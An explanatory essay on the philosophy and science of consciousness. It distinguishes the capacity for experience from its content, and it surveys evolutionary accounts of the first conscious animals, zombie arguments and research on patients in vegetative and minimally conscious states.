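# Explaining the capacity for consciousness and explaining the content of experience

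## Two questions about consciousness

Philosophers of mind mostly use "consciousness" to mean having experiences. The standard explanation of the term comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that a creature is conscious if being that creature is like something from its own point of view. There is something it is like to taste peppermint or to have an itch, but presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. The first fact to explain about consciousness is that some organisms can have experiences. The second is that each experience feels a particular way and is usually an experience of something. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the two facts need different explanations and, if they do, which is harder to explain.

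When a person looks at a ripe tomato in daylight, the eye turns the reflected light into nerve signals, the visual cortex processes them, and the person sees something red and round. One question is why this organism experiences anything at all when it processes light. A camera also responds to the tomato, but few people think a camera has experiences. Another question is why the experience has the look of red rather than the look of a lime or the sound of a trumpet.

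In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers treats the existence of experience and its specific character as separate targets for a theory, and calls its existence the more central. His example is hearing middle C on a piano. Physiologists can trace the sound wave into the ear, through the analysis of its frequencies and on to the auditory cortex, without explaining why an experience accompanies the process or why that experience has its rich tone. The question about character is why experience is the way it is, *given* that it exists, so a person could, in a sense, answer it without explaining why there is any experience.

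### Three things that "capacity" can mean

Writers use the word "capacity" for at least three things. The first is an evolved ability of a species. Human beings can feel pain and oaks presumably cannot, because their lineages evolved differently. The second is an individual's standing ability, which depends on the state of that individual's brain. Someone in dreamless sleep keeps this ability even though, on the common view, they are experiencing nothing. Severe brain damage can destroy it, even though the species keeps its evolved ability. The third, used loosely, is being conscious now, which is strictly the exercise of an ability rather than the ability itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consciousness* (2004) distinguishes the ability from its exercise, noting that on one familiar usage an organism counts as conscious only while it exercises its capacities, so a sleeper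 does not qualify.

An explanation that answers one of these questions can be useless for another. Natural selection might explain why mammals feel pain, but not why a particular patient has failed to wake. *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* (Bayne, 2007) cites researchers who describe anaesthetics as flicking a "thalamocortical switch", meaning that the drugs act on communication between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. If they are right, this explains how a patient loses consciousness for an hour, but not where the capacity for consciousness comes from.

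It helps to reserve "capacity for consciousness" for the standing ability to be conscious, and to use Bayne's term "creature consciousness" when there is currently something it is like to be the organism. Creature consciousness differs from wakefulness, since a dreamer is asleep but has experiences. Waking, dreaming and sedation are *global states*, an organism's overall conditions with respect to consciousness. In *What is a global state of consciousness?*, McKilliam argues that a global state specifies which of the creature's consciousness-related capacities are currently "online", and is not itself an experience. *Just aware enough* (2026) draws a similar distinction in work on machines, between a "capacity" view of awareness and a "transient" one.

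### Two things that "content" can mean

"Content" is ambiguous too. The *phenomenal character* of an experience is how it feels to the subject, such as the reddish look of a tomato or the way a pain hurts. Its *representational content* is what it is about, and so what would make it accurate. An experience of a tomato on a counter is accurate if there is a red, round thing there, and inaccurate if the thing is a white ball under a red lamp. "Content of experience" can cover both, as long as its meaning doesn't change in the middle of an argument.

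Mental representation and conscious feeling often occur together, but several cases suggest that they can occur separately. Levine, in *Cognitive Phenomenology*, points out that the thought that a tomato is red can have the same representational content as the sight of the red tomato, yet nobody supposes that the thought has the reddish look. Unconscious perception is another case. When experimenters mask a picture by immediately showing another, people may deny having seen the first picture even though it subtly affects what they do next. Some state in them represented the picture, but as far as they can tell, it didn't feel like anything.

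In a review of a book by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, Levine describes a contrasting imaginary case in which two people look at the same sky, Norma with a bluish experience and Norman with a yellowish one. Both seem to see the sky accurately. If they do, someone who wants to tie an experience's character to what it represents has to find two properties of the sky, one for each experience to represent.

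*Representationalists* such as Michael Tye and Fred Dretske defend a popular family of theories, which hold that the phenomenal character of an experience just is, or is fixed by, its representational content. Roughly, the reddish look of the tomato consists in the perceiver's representing the way its surface reflects light. If they were right, a theory of what makes mental states be about things would go a long way towards explaining how experiences feel. It would still need to explain why some representations are conscious, since a masked picture can be represented without being consciously experienced. Tye therefore adds that a conscious perceptual state must be "poised", meaning available for deliberation and report.

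### That it is like something, and what it is like

Levine emphasised this division in 2001, and Kriegel names its two parts. The *subjective character* of my experience (Levine calls it "subjectivity") is the fact that there is something it is like for me to see the tomato. Its *qualitative character* is what precisely it is like for me. All conscious experiences have subjective character, while their qualitative character varies from seeing red to hearing middle C. According to Levine, most philosophers who have struggled with consciousness have struggled with qualitative character. Kriegel thinks this focus is mistaken and that the real difficulty is explaining how a state comes to be *for* someone.

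Kriegel answers that a conscious state represents itself. When I see the tomato, my state represents the tomato and, in the background of attention, represents itself as mine. Levine objects that, on the best-developed naturalistic accounts of representation, a state represents whatever reliably causes it, and states do not cause themselves.

In Kriegel's amended theory, self-representation explains both why a state is conscious and how it feels, so the two characters do not have separate explanations. He initially uses self-representation to explain only the "for me", and the representation of the tomato to explain the red. Suppose that my visual system represents the tomato as red, while my state represents itself as a representation of green. On the amended theory, my experience is greenish.

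A mental state has *state consciousness* if there is something it is like to be in it. Bayne prefers to compare creature consciousness with being coloured, and the various forms of state consciousness with being red, being green and so on. Philosophers call a general property such as being coloured a *determinable*, and the specific ways of having it its *determinates*. People tend instead to think of creature consciousness as a property of animals and state consciousness as a property of mental states.

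Anything coloured has some specific colour, so if Bayne's comparison is right, a conscious organism is always conscious in some specific way. This does not apply to the capacity for consciousness, which a dreamless sleeper has without being in any conscious state. The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that one could explain the contents of experience completely and leave its existence a mystery. A full explanation of why a shirt is red also explains why it is coloured, and by the same reasoning, a full explanation of why I am having a reddish experience would explain why I am having an experience.

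The idea survives only if explaining a content means something more modest: explaining why the experience is reddish *rather than* greenish, in a creature we already take to be conscious. Most laboratory work on perception is modest in just this way. Activity in a certain patch of cortex, the fusiform face area, makes the difference between seeing a face and seeing something else. Bayne remarks that the same patch, stimulated in a bottle, would presumably produce no experience of any kind. (Bayne has a theory of the missing ingredient, on which particular experiences are modifications of a single conscious field.)

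### Identity, reduction and supervenience

Any claim about how experiences relate to brains depends on a distinction between types and tokens. The word "tomato" has six letter *tokens*, the individual marks on the page, and four letter *types*: t, o, m and a. Likewise, my headache this morning and my headache last Tuesday are two tokens of one type.

*Identity* is the strongest of the proposed relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, an identity theorist holds that experiences just are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. This is a stronger claim than that a conscious state has a *neural correlate*, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for that state. Type identity is the claim that each kind of mental state is one kind of physical state, so that pain is the same sort of neural activity wherever it occurs.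 Token identity is the weaker claim that each particular mental event is some physical event, though the kinds need not match. Similarly, every clock is a physical object, but a sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch share no physical make-up that makes them clocks. Philosophers speak of *multiple realisation* when physically different systems can share a kind of mental state in this way.

Levine calls a theory of consciousness *reductive* if it states what conscious experience consists in without using the notion of consciousness. The identity theory is reductive in this sense, and so is Tye's theory, since it mentions only representation and availability. Levine borrows Jerry Fodor's line that if intentionality (the aboutness of mental states) is real, it must be "really something else".

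*Supervenience* is a relation of dependence in which there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Two physically different brains might still be mentally alike. Someone can accept that the physical facts fix the mental ones without being able to explain why, so Levine denies that a commitment to supervenience amounts to a reductive theory. Chalmers focuses on how strong the dependence is. A physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacked experience might be logically impossible, or it might be ruled out only by the laws of nature. Chalmers takes the second view, which leads him to reject materialism.

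### Which is harder to explain?

On one well-known position, the capacity for consciousness seems easier to explain than the content of experience. In *Consciousness Reconsidered*, from the early 1990s, Owen Flanagan commits his theory to the view that "the capacity to experience things evolved" along with the nervous system (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Flanagan's Constructive Naturalism*). In *Buddhism and the Scientific Image*, Flanagan (2014) says that every mental state, conscious or not, is "some bodily state or other". This is token identity, and "bodily" leaves room for more than the brain. Flanagan accepts type identity only for sensations and maybe for the basic emotions. Members of a species who see a certain red in the same way may well be in the same or very similar bodily states, but different bodies realise the thought that today is Saturday in different ways.

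Flanagan offers this hybrid as an inference to the best explanation and adds that scientists who work on its assumptions are doing well. He does not rank the two explanations by difficulty, but his claims about what mental states are suggest that content is harder to explain than the capacity for consciousness. If the capacity evolved, biologists can hope to explain it as they explain other capacities, whereas kinds of content beyond sensation may not correspond neatly to kinds of bodily state. Even the simpler contents are far from being explained, since Flanagan grants that nobody yet knows how the brain realises the sight of a paper clip.

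Leidenhag (2018), in *The mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's normative mind science*, objects that this physicalism never explains the mind and so amounts to mysterianism, the position Flanagan most wants to avoid. Mysterianism holds that consciousness is natural but forever beyond our understanding. Flanagan had earlier replied to the mysterians that they set the bar for intelligibility too high, since we accept it when physicists infer electrons from the tracks in a cloud chamber. This reply seems to me only half successful. It gives a good reason to believe that experiences are bodily events, but someone can believe that and still not see why those events feel like anything.

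The opposing claim is that science can map the contents of experience onto brains without explaining why experience exists. Its main support is what Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, named the *hard problem* of why physical processes come with any experience at all. Chalmers contrasts it with "easy" problems such as explaining attention, verbal report, or the difference between wakefulness and sleep. These may take a century or two to solve, but each can be solved by finding the mechanism that performs some function. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, it made no sense to ask why DNA was also a gene. But after scientists explain how the brain performs a function, it still makes sense to ask why experience accompanies it. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that oscillations in the cortex, at 35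 to 75 cycles a second, bind the separately processed features of an object together. Even if these oscillations explain how the brain combines the tomato's colour with its shape, they would not explain why the binding comes with an experience.

This argument supports only half of the opposing claim. Chalmers also finds the character of experience puzzling. It seems conceivable that red things could have looked the way blue things do. A list of which brain states go with which colours would not remove this puzzle.

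Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long study of how to assess consciousness in AI systems, identify the confusion that threatens here. They set the hard problem against the *mapping problem*, the problem of which physical or functional organisation goes with which experience, and they think researchers can work on the mapping without first solving the hard problem, so long as a lawful and discoverable mapping exists. They then warn that this contrast between two explanatory projects is not the contrast between consciousness as such and its contents. People easily run the two together. Crossing them yields four questions:

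| | Which organisation goes with it? | Why does that organisation go with it? |
|---|---|---|
| **That there is any experience** | How does a person's brain under anaesthesia differ from the same brain when the person is conscious? | Why does the activity of the conscious person's brain come with any experience? |
| **What the experience is like** | Which brain activity goes with seeing red, and which with seeing green? | Why does the one activity come with a reddish experience and not a greenish one? |

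The mapping problem covers the left-hand column, including the question about anaesthesia, because Chandaria and colleagues count even a single felt difference between things going well and things going badly as content. Finding out which contents a system has therefore includes finding out whether it has any. The hard problem, strictly stated, is the upper question on the right. Both questions on the right belong to what Levine named the *explanatory gap*, the apparent failure of physical facts to let us understand why a state feels as it does.

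Much of the appeal of the opposing claim, that content is easier to explain than existence, comes from comparing questions diagonally. The lower left question, on which laboratories make steady progress, is compared with the upper right one, on which they make little or none. A fair comparison would use two questions from the same column, where the difference in difficulty is much less obvious. Flanagan's evolutionary claim fits neither column well, because why an ability arose and spread among animals is a historical question. One could answer it in detail without knowing which features of a nervous system the ability depends on.

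## The first conscious animals: how evolution explains a capacity

Supporting Flanagan's claim that the capacity for experience evolved along with the nervous system requires explaining which animals acquired the capacity, when, and what it did for them. The most detailed attempt comes from the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka, who place the first conscious animals in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. They are looking for the origin of "minimal" consciousness, which in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) includes any sensory experience at all, such as seeing, being hungry or sensing the position of one's limbs.

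### A marker borrowed from the study of life

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who worked on the origin of life. Biologists have never agreed on what life is, but their lists of its characteristics overlap heavily. Gánti's list had eight: maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. He then looked for a single property that could not arise in nature unless some system already had all eight. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to found lineages that can go on varying without practical limit, as DNA allows. If unlimited heredity exists, the transition to life must already be complete, so chemists can study when and how unlimited heredity arose without agreeing on what life is. Viruses have unlimited heredity and may not be alive, but they aren't a counterexample,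 because they can copy themselves only inside living hosts and so could not have existed before life did.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the method to consciousness. They begin with eight hallmarks that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for it. An animal with all eight combines information from its senses, memory and evaluations, and broadcasts the result back to all of them. It perceives whole objects, such as a blue box, and not just separate features. It attends to some things and excludes others, represents the world and its own body, and integrates information over time. It also evaluates what it meets, acts through a body, and registers the difference between itself and everything else. Birch and colleagues claim only that a living organism with all eight is conscious, given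 the actual laws of nature. Some of the eight may be unnecessary, so even a panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some experience, can accept the list.

In place of unlimited heredity, Ginsburg and Jablonka put *unlimited associative learning*. Associative learning is the kind Pavlov's dogs did when they learned that a sound meant food, and very many animals can do it in simple forms. Five further abilities make it unlimited. Imagine a reef fish that eats snails:

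- It can learn about a compound of features, such as a snail with yellow stripes and a sour smell, when neither the stripes nor the smell would be a reliable guide alone.
- The compound can be novel, so that the fish has no inborn reaction to it and no history with it.
- It can learn in chains, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. Once it knows that these snails are bad to eat, it comes to avoid the weed they live on, though the weed never did it any harm.
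- It can learn across a gap in time (trace conditioning), when the snail has gone before the sickness begins.
- It can quickly revise its values. If a favourite food turns bad, it soon stops visiting the places where it used to find that food.

"Unlimited" means that the possible associations are so numerous that no animal could form them all in a lifetime.

A fish with these abilities seems to need all the hallmarks. To learn about the striped, sour-smelling snail, it has to combine two senses, bind the features into one object and pick that object out from the background. To learn across the gap, it has to retain something of the snail after the snail has gone. It needs some way of evaluating outcomes to learn what is worth pursuing, and it has to tell the changes it causes from those that happen anyway to learn what its movements achieve. Birch and colleagues argue that the five abilities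 share mechanisms, although they do not logically imply one another, and predict that they will tend to evolve together, develop together and be impaired together by brain injury.

If an animal can learn in this way, its lineage has completed the transition to consciousness, but a simpler animal that cannot might still be conscious. The marker is also unreliable for individuals. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, hold that a newborn baby is already conscious because it has the kind of brain that evolved for such learning, although it has not yet stored the memories that the learning requires. Birch and colleagues treat artificial intelligence as they treat viruses. They argue that a machine that learned this way without the hallmarks would owe its ability to the conscious animals who built it.

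### Which animals pass

Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates can learn in this way, as can octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies. They tentatively exclude sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms. As of their 2020 paper, they knew of no experiment that had tested all the components of this learning together in any animal. Researchers had found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but always in separate studies. Honey bees can learn about novel compound visual stimuli and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but no one had tested them on second-order conditioning with novel compounds. Their trace conditioning is hard to interpret because some of the odour may still be in the air when the reward arrives. Jablonka and Ginsburg now write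 that unlimited associative learning "has been found in all tested vertebrates", a stronger claim than those separate studies support.

The exclusions are no more certain, since experimenters have found second-order taste learning in a pond snail. An animal can also fail a test because of how the test is designed. According to Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, standard laboratory tasks for conscious processing give strong evidence in mammals and birds but mixed or limited results in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. Many of these tasks require long training and are poorly suited to the animals' natural behaviour.

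A deeper doubt is whether this kind of learning requires consciousness. The evidence has to come from people, because they can say whether they noticed something. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book written before Birch became their co-author, describes how much people can learn without noticing. In one experiment, psychologists showed people pictures that they did not consciously see, and gave them an electric shock as each picture disappeared. The participants' skin began to show a fear response to the pictures. Even rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid shocks to their legs, although no information about the shocks could reach their brains.

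None of these cases amounts to unlimited associative learning. The wallaby was a novel compound, but the participants did not go on to use it to learn about anything else. Birch knew of no experiment that had tested whether people can do second-order conditioning with things they have not consciously perceived, so the central link in the theory was untested. It could be tested in patients with blindsight, who respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. The theory predicts that they will manage simple learning about those objects but not the unlimited kind. If they also managed the unlimited kind, it would not require consciousness, though consciousness might still make it faster or more reliable.

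Some researchers reject the list of hallmarks. Higher-order theorists think that a mental state is conscious only if the animal represents itself as being in that state, which nothing on the list requires. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that unlimited associative learning may be a sign of an intelligent "cognitive consciousness" that involves no experience. He thinks that only birds and mammals have experiences. He draws on his work with Helen, a monkey who could still get around well by sight after losing her visual cortex, though she apparently lacked normal visual experience.

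The Cambrian date depends on which animals are capable of this learning. If nearly all living vertebrates are, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor was too, and vertebrates go back to the Cambrian. Fossil brains of Cambrian arthropods and vertebrates also show structures like those that support such learning in their living relatives. Octopuses and their relatives appeared about 250 million years later. By this account, consciousness arose two or three times, depending on whether arthropods and vertebrates inherited it from a shared ancestor. The marker gives only the latest date by which consciousness arose in each lineage, since simpler kinds of experience could be older. Ginsburg and Jablonka also think that learning helped drive the Cambrian explosion, in which almost all the major animal groups appeared, because animals that could learn were better at hunting and at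 escaping predators, which forced other species to change. Birch and colleagues concede that no experiment could test this last claim.

### From metabolism to a point of view

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, also treats the Cambrian as a turning point, but he works forwards from the chemistry of cells. A living cell uses energy and raw materials to keep itself in order while its surroundings tend towards disorder, and sensing helps it do this. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds ago. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls such activity "proto-cognitive" and thinks it gives the cell a minimal point of view, richer than that of a digital camera, which also senses and computes but does nothing to keep itself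 alive. He does not quite rule out that bacteria feel something, but he works with the more cautious view that experience requires a richer interplay of sensing and action.

That interplay took a long time to develop. Animals arose perhaps 800 to 900 million years ago and nervous systems perhaps 700 million years ago. A nerve cell can affect a distant cell quickly without affecting all the cells in between. Nervous systems may at first have served mainly to coordinate the animal's own body, since the soft-bodied creatures of the Ediacaran period, just before the Cambrian, had no legs or claws and show no sign of complicated eyes. Cambrian animals had limbs and image-forming eyes, and many hunted or fled from others, so nervous systems increasingly had to use perception to guide action. Godfrey-Smith thinks that from then on the differences between animals are mostly matters of degree.

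In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that if materialism is true, experience probably came by degrees. If experience switched on suddenly while the biology changed smoothly, that would look like dualism, unless the biology also included an abrupt change, like water freezing. It is hard to understand what it would mean for experience to be partly present. Godfrey-Smith tries to make room for the idea by arguing that calling experience graded does not amount to claiming that plants and bacteria are conscious, just as saying that height comes in degrees does not amount to claiming that more people are tall.

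The main scientific objection to this picture is that people sense and do a great deal without any experience. On one influential model, the visual pathway for recognising objects produces visual experience, but a separate pathway that guides reaching and moving around does not. An animal might then navigate well and feel nothing, and experience might be rare, late to evolve, and dependent on sophisticated forms of memory and attention. Godfrey-Smith answers that these newer abilities may have transformed older kinds of experience rather than created experience. Pain and breathlessness interrupt whatever a person is doing, and they do not seem to need an elaborate model of the world. This makes it plausible that such feelings are old, but it is weaker evidence that a Cambrian fish had them, because the people who report breathlessness also have the newer abilities.

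### What a selection explanation delivers

A history of this kind shows how the capacity could have been assembled. Natural selection could explain why it spread. Selection can spread a trait when individuals differ in it, the difference affects how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Suppose that in a population of small sea animals, one in a thousand can weigh hunger against danger on a single scale, while the rest follow fixed rules. Suppose also that the weighers leave 1 per cent more surviving offspring, and that offspring make decisions the same way their parents do. The ratio of weighers to rule-followers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After about 700 generations, the ratio has grown 999-fold and weighers make up half the population.

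This explains why most of the later animals are weighers, but not how their brains do the weighing or what produced the first weigher. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen urged his colleagues to ask separately about a trait's mechanism, its adaptive value, its evolutionary history and its development in the individual. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) recommend keeping these questions separate for consciousness too. Their paper introduces a theme issue of a Royal Society journal in which 28 scholars discuss what consciousness might be for.

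A popular proposal is that pleasant and unpleasant feelings supply the single scale. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch argue that an animal that is hungry, cold and in danger needs a common scale for comparing these things. Hermit crabs trade off their needs flexibly when they decide whether to leave one shell for another, whereas the roundworm *C. elegans* handles trade-offs more rigidly, in a way that Brown and Birch think requires no consciousness. Léa Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that feelings began as rough signals of what was good for the organism and then became goals themselves, which is why animals sometimes pursue pleasure to their own harm. Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller propose that separation came to feel bad and company good, which kept animals in groups together as their neighbours became harder to predict. Jonathan Crystal looks instead to memory of particular past events.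 Rats seem able to recall what happened, where and when, which lets them use information that did not seem important at the time.

Fitch and colleagues expect many of these proposals to be right about different aspects of consciousness. They also warn that a trait's present use may not be the reason it evolved. Dinosaurs had feathers before any of them flew, and ostriches still have feathers although they no longer fly. One contributor, Irina Mikhalevich, points out that a kind of consciousness may have no function of its own. For instance, conscious perception might be an adaptation and felt pleasure its by-product, or the reverse.

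De Weerd and Dung (2025) raise a more damaging problem in *How to Live in the Moment*. They mainly criticize the philosopher Walter Veit, who argues that Cambrian animals faced much harder trade-offs because their bodies could do so many new things, and that feelings evolved to settle these trade-offs. De Weerd and Dung reply that this gives a function to *valence*, the marking of things as good or bad, but does not show that animals had to feel it. Veit grants that an unconscious system could settle the trade-offs but says that a conscious one would do so more efficiently. De Weerd and Dung find no evidence that it would. The same question arises for Brown and Birch's common currency. An experiment could help answer it, for example by showing that a brain mechanism for making trade-offs works differently when people are conscious of the options.

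### A duplicate without experience

Even a successful experiment of that sort would not satisfy everyone. Philosophers use the word *zombie* for an exact physical duplicate of a conscious creature that has no experience. A zombie duplicate of the first conscious fish would have nerve cells that do all the same things. It would learn about snails, weigh hunger against danger and leave just as many offspring. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable without contradiction, that what is conceivable in this way is possible, and that if zombies are possible, experience is something beyond the physical facts. The selection story could be true of a whole population of zombies, so it seems to explain why animals have a certain organisation but not why they have experiences.

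Fitch and colleagues answer that if experience has any function, a creature without experience could not carry it out, so the idea of a zombie fails. They imagine an animal that pulls away from harm but feels no pain, and so never learns to avoid the source. This example doesn't support their claim, because an animal that fails to learn differs physically from one that succeeds, and so isn't a zombie in Chalmers's sense. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that they may seem to be begging the question, and they are betting that science will eventually explain what now looks inexplicable.

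Godfrey-Smith gives a better reply by attacking the step from conceivability to possibility. Following Nagel, he distinguishes two ways of imagining. People imagine a feeling by imagining having it, and they imagine a brain by imagining seeing it. They can always do one without the other, so zombies would seem possible even if materialism were true. That they seem possible is therefore no evidence against materialism. Godfrey-Smith adds that people tend to picture the brain as machinery. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as if into a mill and finding only parts that push one another. But inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Intuitions formed on cogs and levers are a poor guide to what such processes can produce. If this is right, the zombie argument fails,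 but materialists still have to explain how experience is related to these processes.

Some of them say that experience and nervous system activity are identical. Lightning is an electrical discharge, so there is no question of why it accompanies the discharge. Likewise, if a fish's experience is certain activity in its nervous system, then selection for the activity was selection for the experience, and there is no further question about why they go together. Jablonka and Ginsburg come close to this view when they write that minimal experience is "constituted" by the processes behind their hallmarks. Saul Kripke used the idea of identity against materialism. *Evolving Across the Explanatory Gap* (Godfrey-Smith 2019) recounts his argument that a true identity is necessary, so if either experience or brain activity could exist without the other, they are not identical. An identity theorist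 must therefore hold that they only seem separable. Levine's explanatory gap also remains, because physics explains why a discharge flashes and thunders, but neuroscience has no comparable explanation for feelings. Jablonka and Ginsburg concede that there is "some gap" here.

Another reply is that the gap will narrow as biologists fill in the steps. Fitch and colleagues recall that life once seemed to need a vital spark, until scientists explained the processes of living things mechanically. Chalmers answers that the vitalists doubted only whether mechanisms could perform certain functions, which is an "easy" problem in his sense. Godfrey-Smith aims only to narrow the gap and change how people frame the problem. It is less baffling that an animal feels something if it already seeks some conditions, avoids others and has a point of view. How much this helps depends on whether a bacterium has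 a simpler form of the point of view a fish has, or whether "point of view" means something different in each case.

Selection may explain why there are conscious animals even if none of these replies works. If, as Chalmers holds, laws of nature connect experience to certain kinds of organisation, then selection for that organisation also produced experience, much as selection for a molecule that carries oxygen gave vertebrates red blood. Birch and colleagues can set zombies aside because they need only this claim. But the connection between organisation and experience, whether it is an identity or a law, did not evolve, so an account of what early animals gained from their brains cannot explain it.

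### What the first experiences were like

Evolutionary accounts are most informative about whether early experience felt good or bad. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the oldest feelings may have been what the physiologist Derek Denton called "primordial emotions", such as thirst, the need for salt and the feeling of not having enough air. De Weerd and Dung report that Veit also thinks feeling good or bad came before conscious perception of the surroundings. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that feeling good or bad depends on the whole set of abilities, which would mean that the first conscious animals already perceived whole objects. They also suspect that those animals suffered more than their descendants, because an animal that learns from partial cues mistakes many harmless things for threats, and ways of forgetting false alarms evolved only later.

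Godfrey-Smith describes a person's experience at any moment as a broad profile to which mood, energy and bodily comfort all contribute, whatever the person is attending to. If he is right about people, a simple early animal might have had background feelings of this sort while being conscious of almost nothing definite.

Biologists can investigate the structure of experience in living animals. In *The Explanandum*, Veit (2023) adopts a scheme by Birch and two colleagues with five dimensions: how finely an animal perceives, how richly it evaluates, how unified its experience is at a time, how far it connects experiences over time, and what sense it has of itself. Each comes with tests. For instance, experimenters can train an animal to respond to something in one half of its visual field, then see whether it responds to the same thing in the other half. They cannot run such tests on a Cambrian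 fish, but its fossil eyes and living relatives give some idea of what it could tell apart, and so of what its experiences could represent.

The phenomenal character of those experiences is harder to explain. Selection can help to explain why injury feels bad, if bad feelings make animals avoid what causes them. It can't explain in the same way why red things look the way they do, because a fish to which they looked the way green things look to its neighbours would find the same food and leave as many offspring.

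## Unresponsive patients: what keeps a person conscious

A stroke, a blow to the head or an anaesthetic can make a person unconscious within seconds. Doctors then have to find out whether the patient is conscious before they can ask what the patient is conscious of, and the patient usually cannot tell them.

A patient in a *coma* lies with closed eyes and cannot be woken. Some patients who survive a coma pass into a *vegetative state*, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a *minimally conscious state* show faint and inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a mirror with their eyes or squeezing a hand when a nurse asks them to. In general anaesthesia, drugs make a person reversibly unresponsive, and normally unconscious as well.

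Doctors tell these conditions apart mostly by behaviour. On the Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, a patient who gives a thumbs-up on request scores higher than one who moves only in response to pain. But people can be conscious and unresponsive. McKilliam points out that surgical patients under ketamine stop experiencing the world around them yet remain conscious. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen described the vegetative state as "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence" to the journalist Heidi Ledford, in *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*.

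### The brainstem and the thalamus

In 1949 the physiologists Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun passed a current through the brainstem of lightly anaesthetised cats. The current replaced the slow waves in the cortex with the fast, shallow activity of an alert animal. Later researchers found groups of cells in the upper brainstem that keep the cortex active, partly through the thalamus. A small injury there can put someone in a coma even if the cortex is unharmed. An injury lower down, at the front of the brainstem, can instead leave a person *locked in*, meaning conscious but able to move little except the eyes.

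The brainstem might be only an *enabling cause* of consciousness, as a power station is of a film showing. If the power fails, the screen goes dark, but the power station is not part of the film. Or brainstem activity might partly *constitute* an experience, meaning that the experience consists partly in that activity. McKilliam distinguishes between abilities in a similar way. Breathing enables consciousness, but one can say what breathing is without mentioning consciousness, whereas nobody can say what it is to experience colour without mentioning consciousness.

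This test works better for abilities than for parts of the brain, because both the thalamus and the cortex can be described without mentioning consciousness. For a part of the brain, it is more useful to ask whether something else could do its job without changing the experience. If an artificial supply of the right chemicals could keep the cortex awake, the upper brainstem would seem to support experience without constituting it. The thalamus is harder to classify because it exchanges signals with the cortex continuously. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues described a man who had been minimally conscious for six years when surgeons placed electrodes in his thalamus. While the current was on, he responded more often, controlled his limbs better and ate more by mouth. The current may have restored the arousal his cortex needed, or it may have repaired a circuit whose activity constitutes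 experience. Such experiments cannot settle the matter alone, because removing or restoring a necessary part has the same effect on consciousness whether the part supports experience or constitutes it.

The distinction affects what we can learn from a neural correlate. McKilliam notes that researchers mostly look for activity that suffices for an experience in a healthy adult who is already conscious. They take the brainstem's contribution for granted. A doctor can't determine from such a correlate whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, because the patient may have lost the brainstem's contribution.

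### Imagining tennis

Owen had already found that some vegetative patients' brains responded to speech. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?*, neurologists and anaesthetists kept asking him, "but is he conscious?" In 2006 he and his colleagues gave a more demanding test to a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state. While she lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, they asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to rest. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house.

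When she heard the tennis instruction, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. The house instruction produced activity in areas that people use to find their way around. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers. Owen and his colleagues concluded that she was conscious and was doing what they asked.

Critics replied that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, answered that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's responses lasted the full 30 seconds, until she was told to rest, and occurred in the areas for movement and navigation. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The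 man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those areas.

That control makes it unlikely that the words alone were responsible, although it involved only one person. It does not rule out an unconscious process that carries out instructions. Two of the critics, Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, wanted evidence that the activity could not occur without the behaviour it supposedly indicated. Owen and colleagues dismissed this as a demand for infinitely many experiments. That seems hasty, because experimenters could look for the same response to instructions in people under deep anaesthesia, and finding it there would be strong evidence against the test. Until someone finds it, consciousness is the better explanation of a response that starts and stops on request and lasts half a minute.

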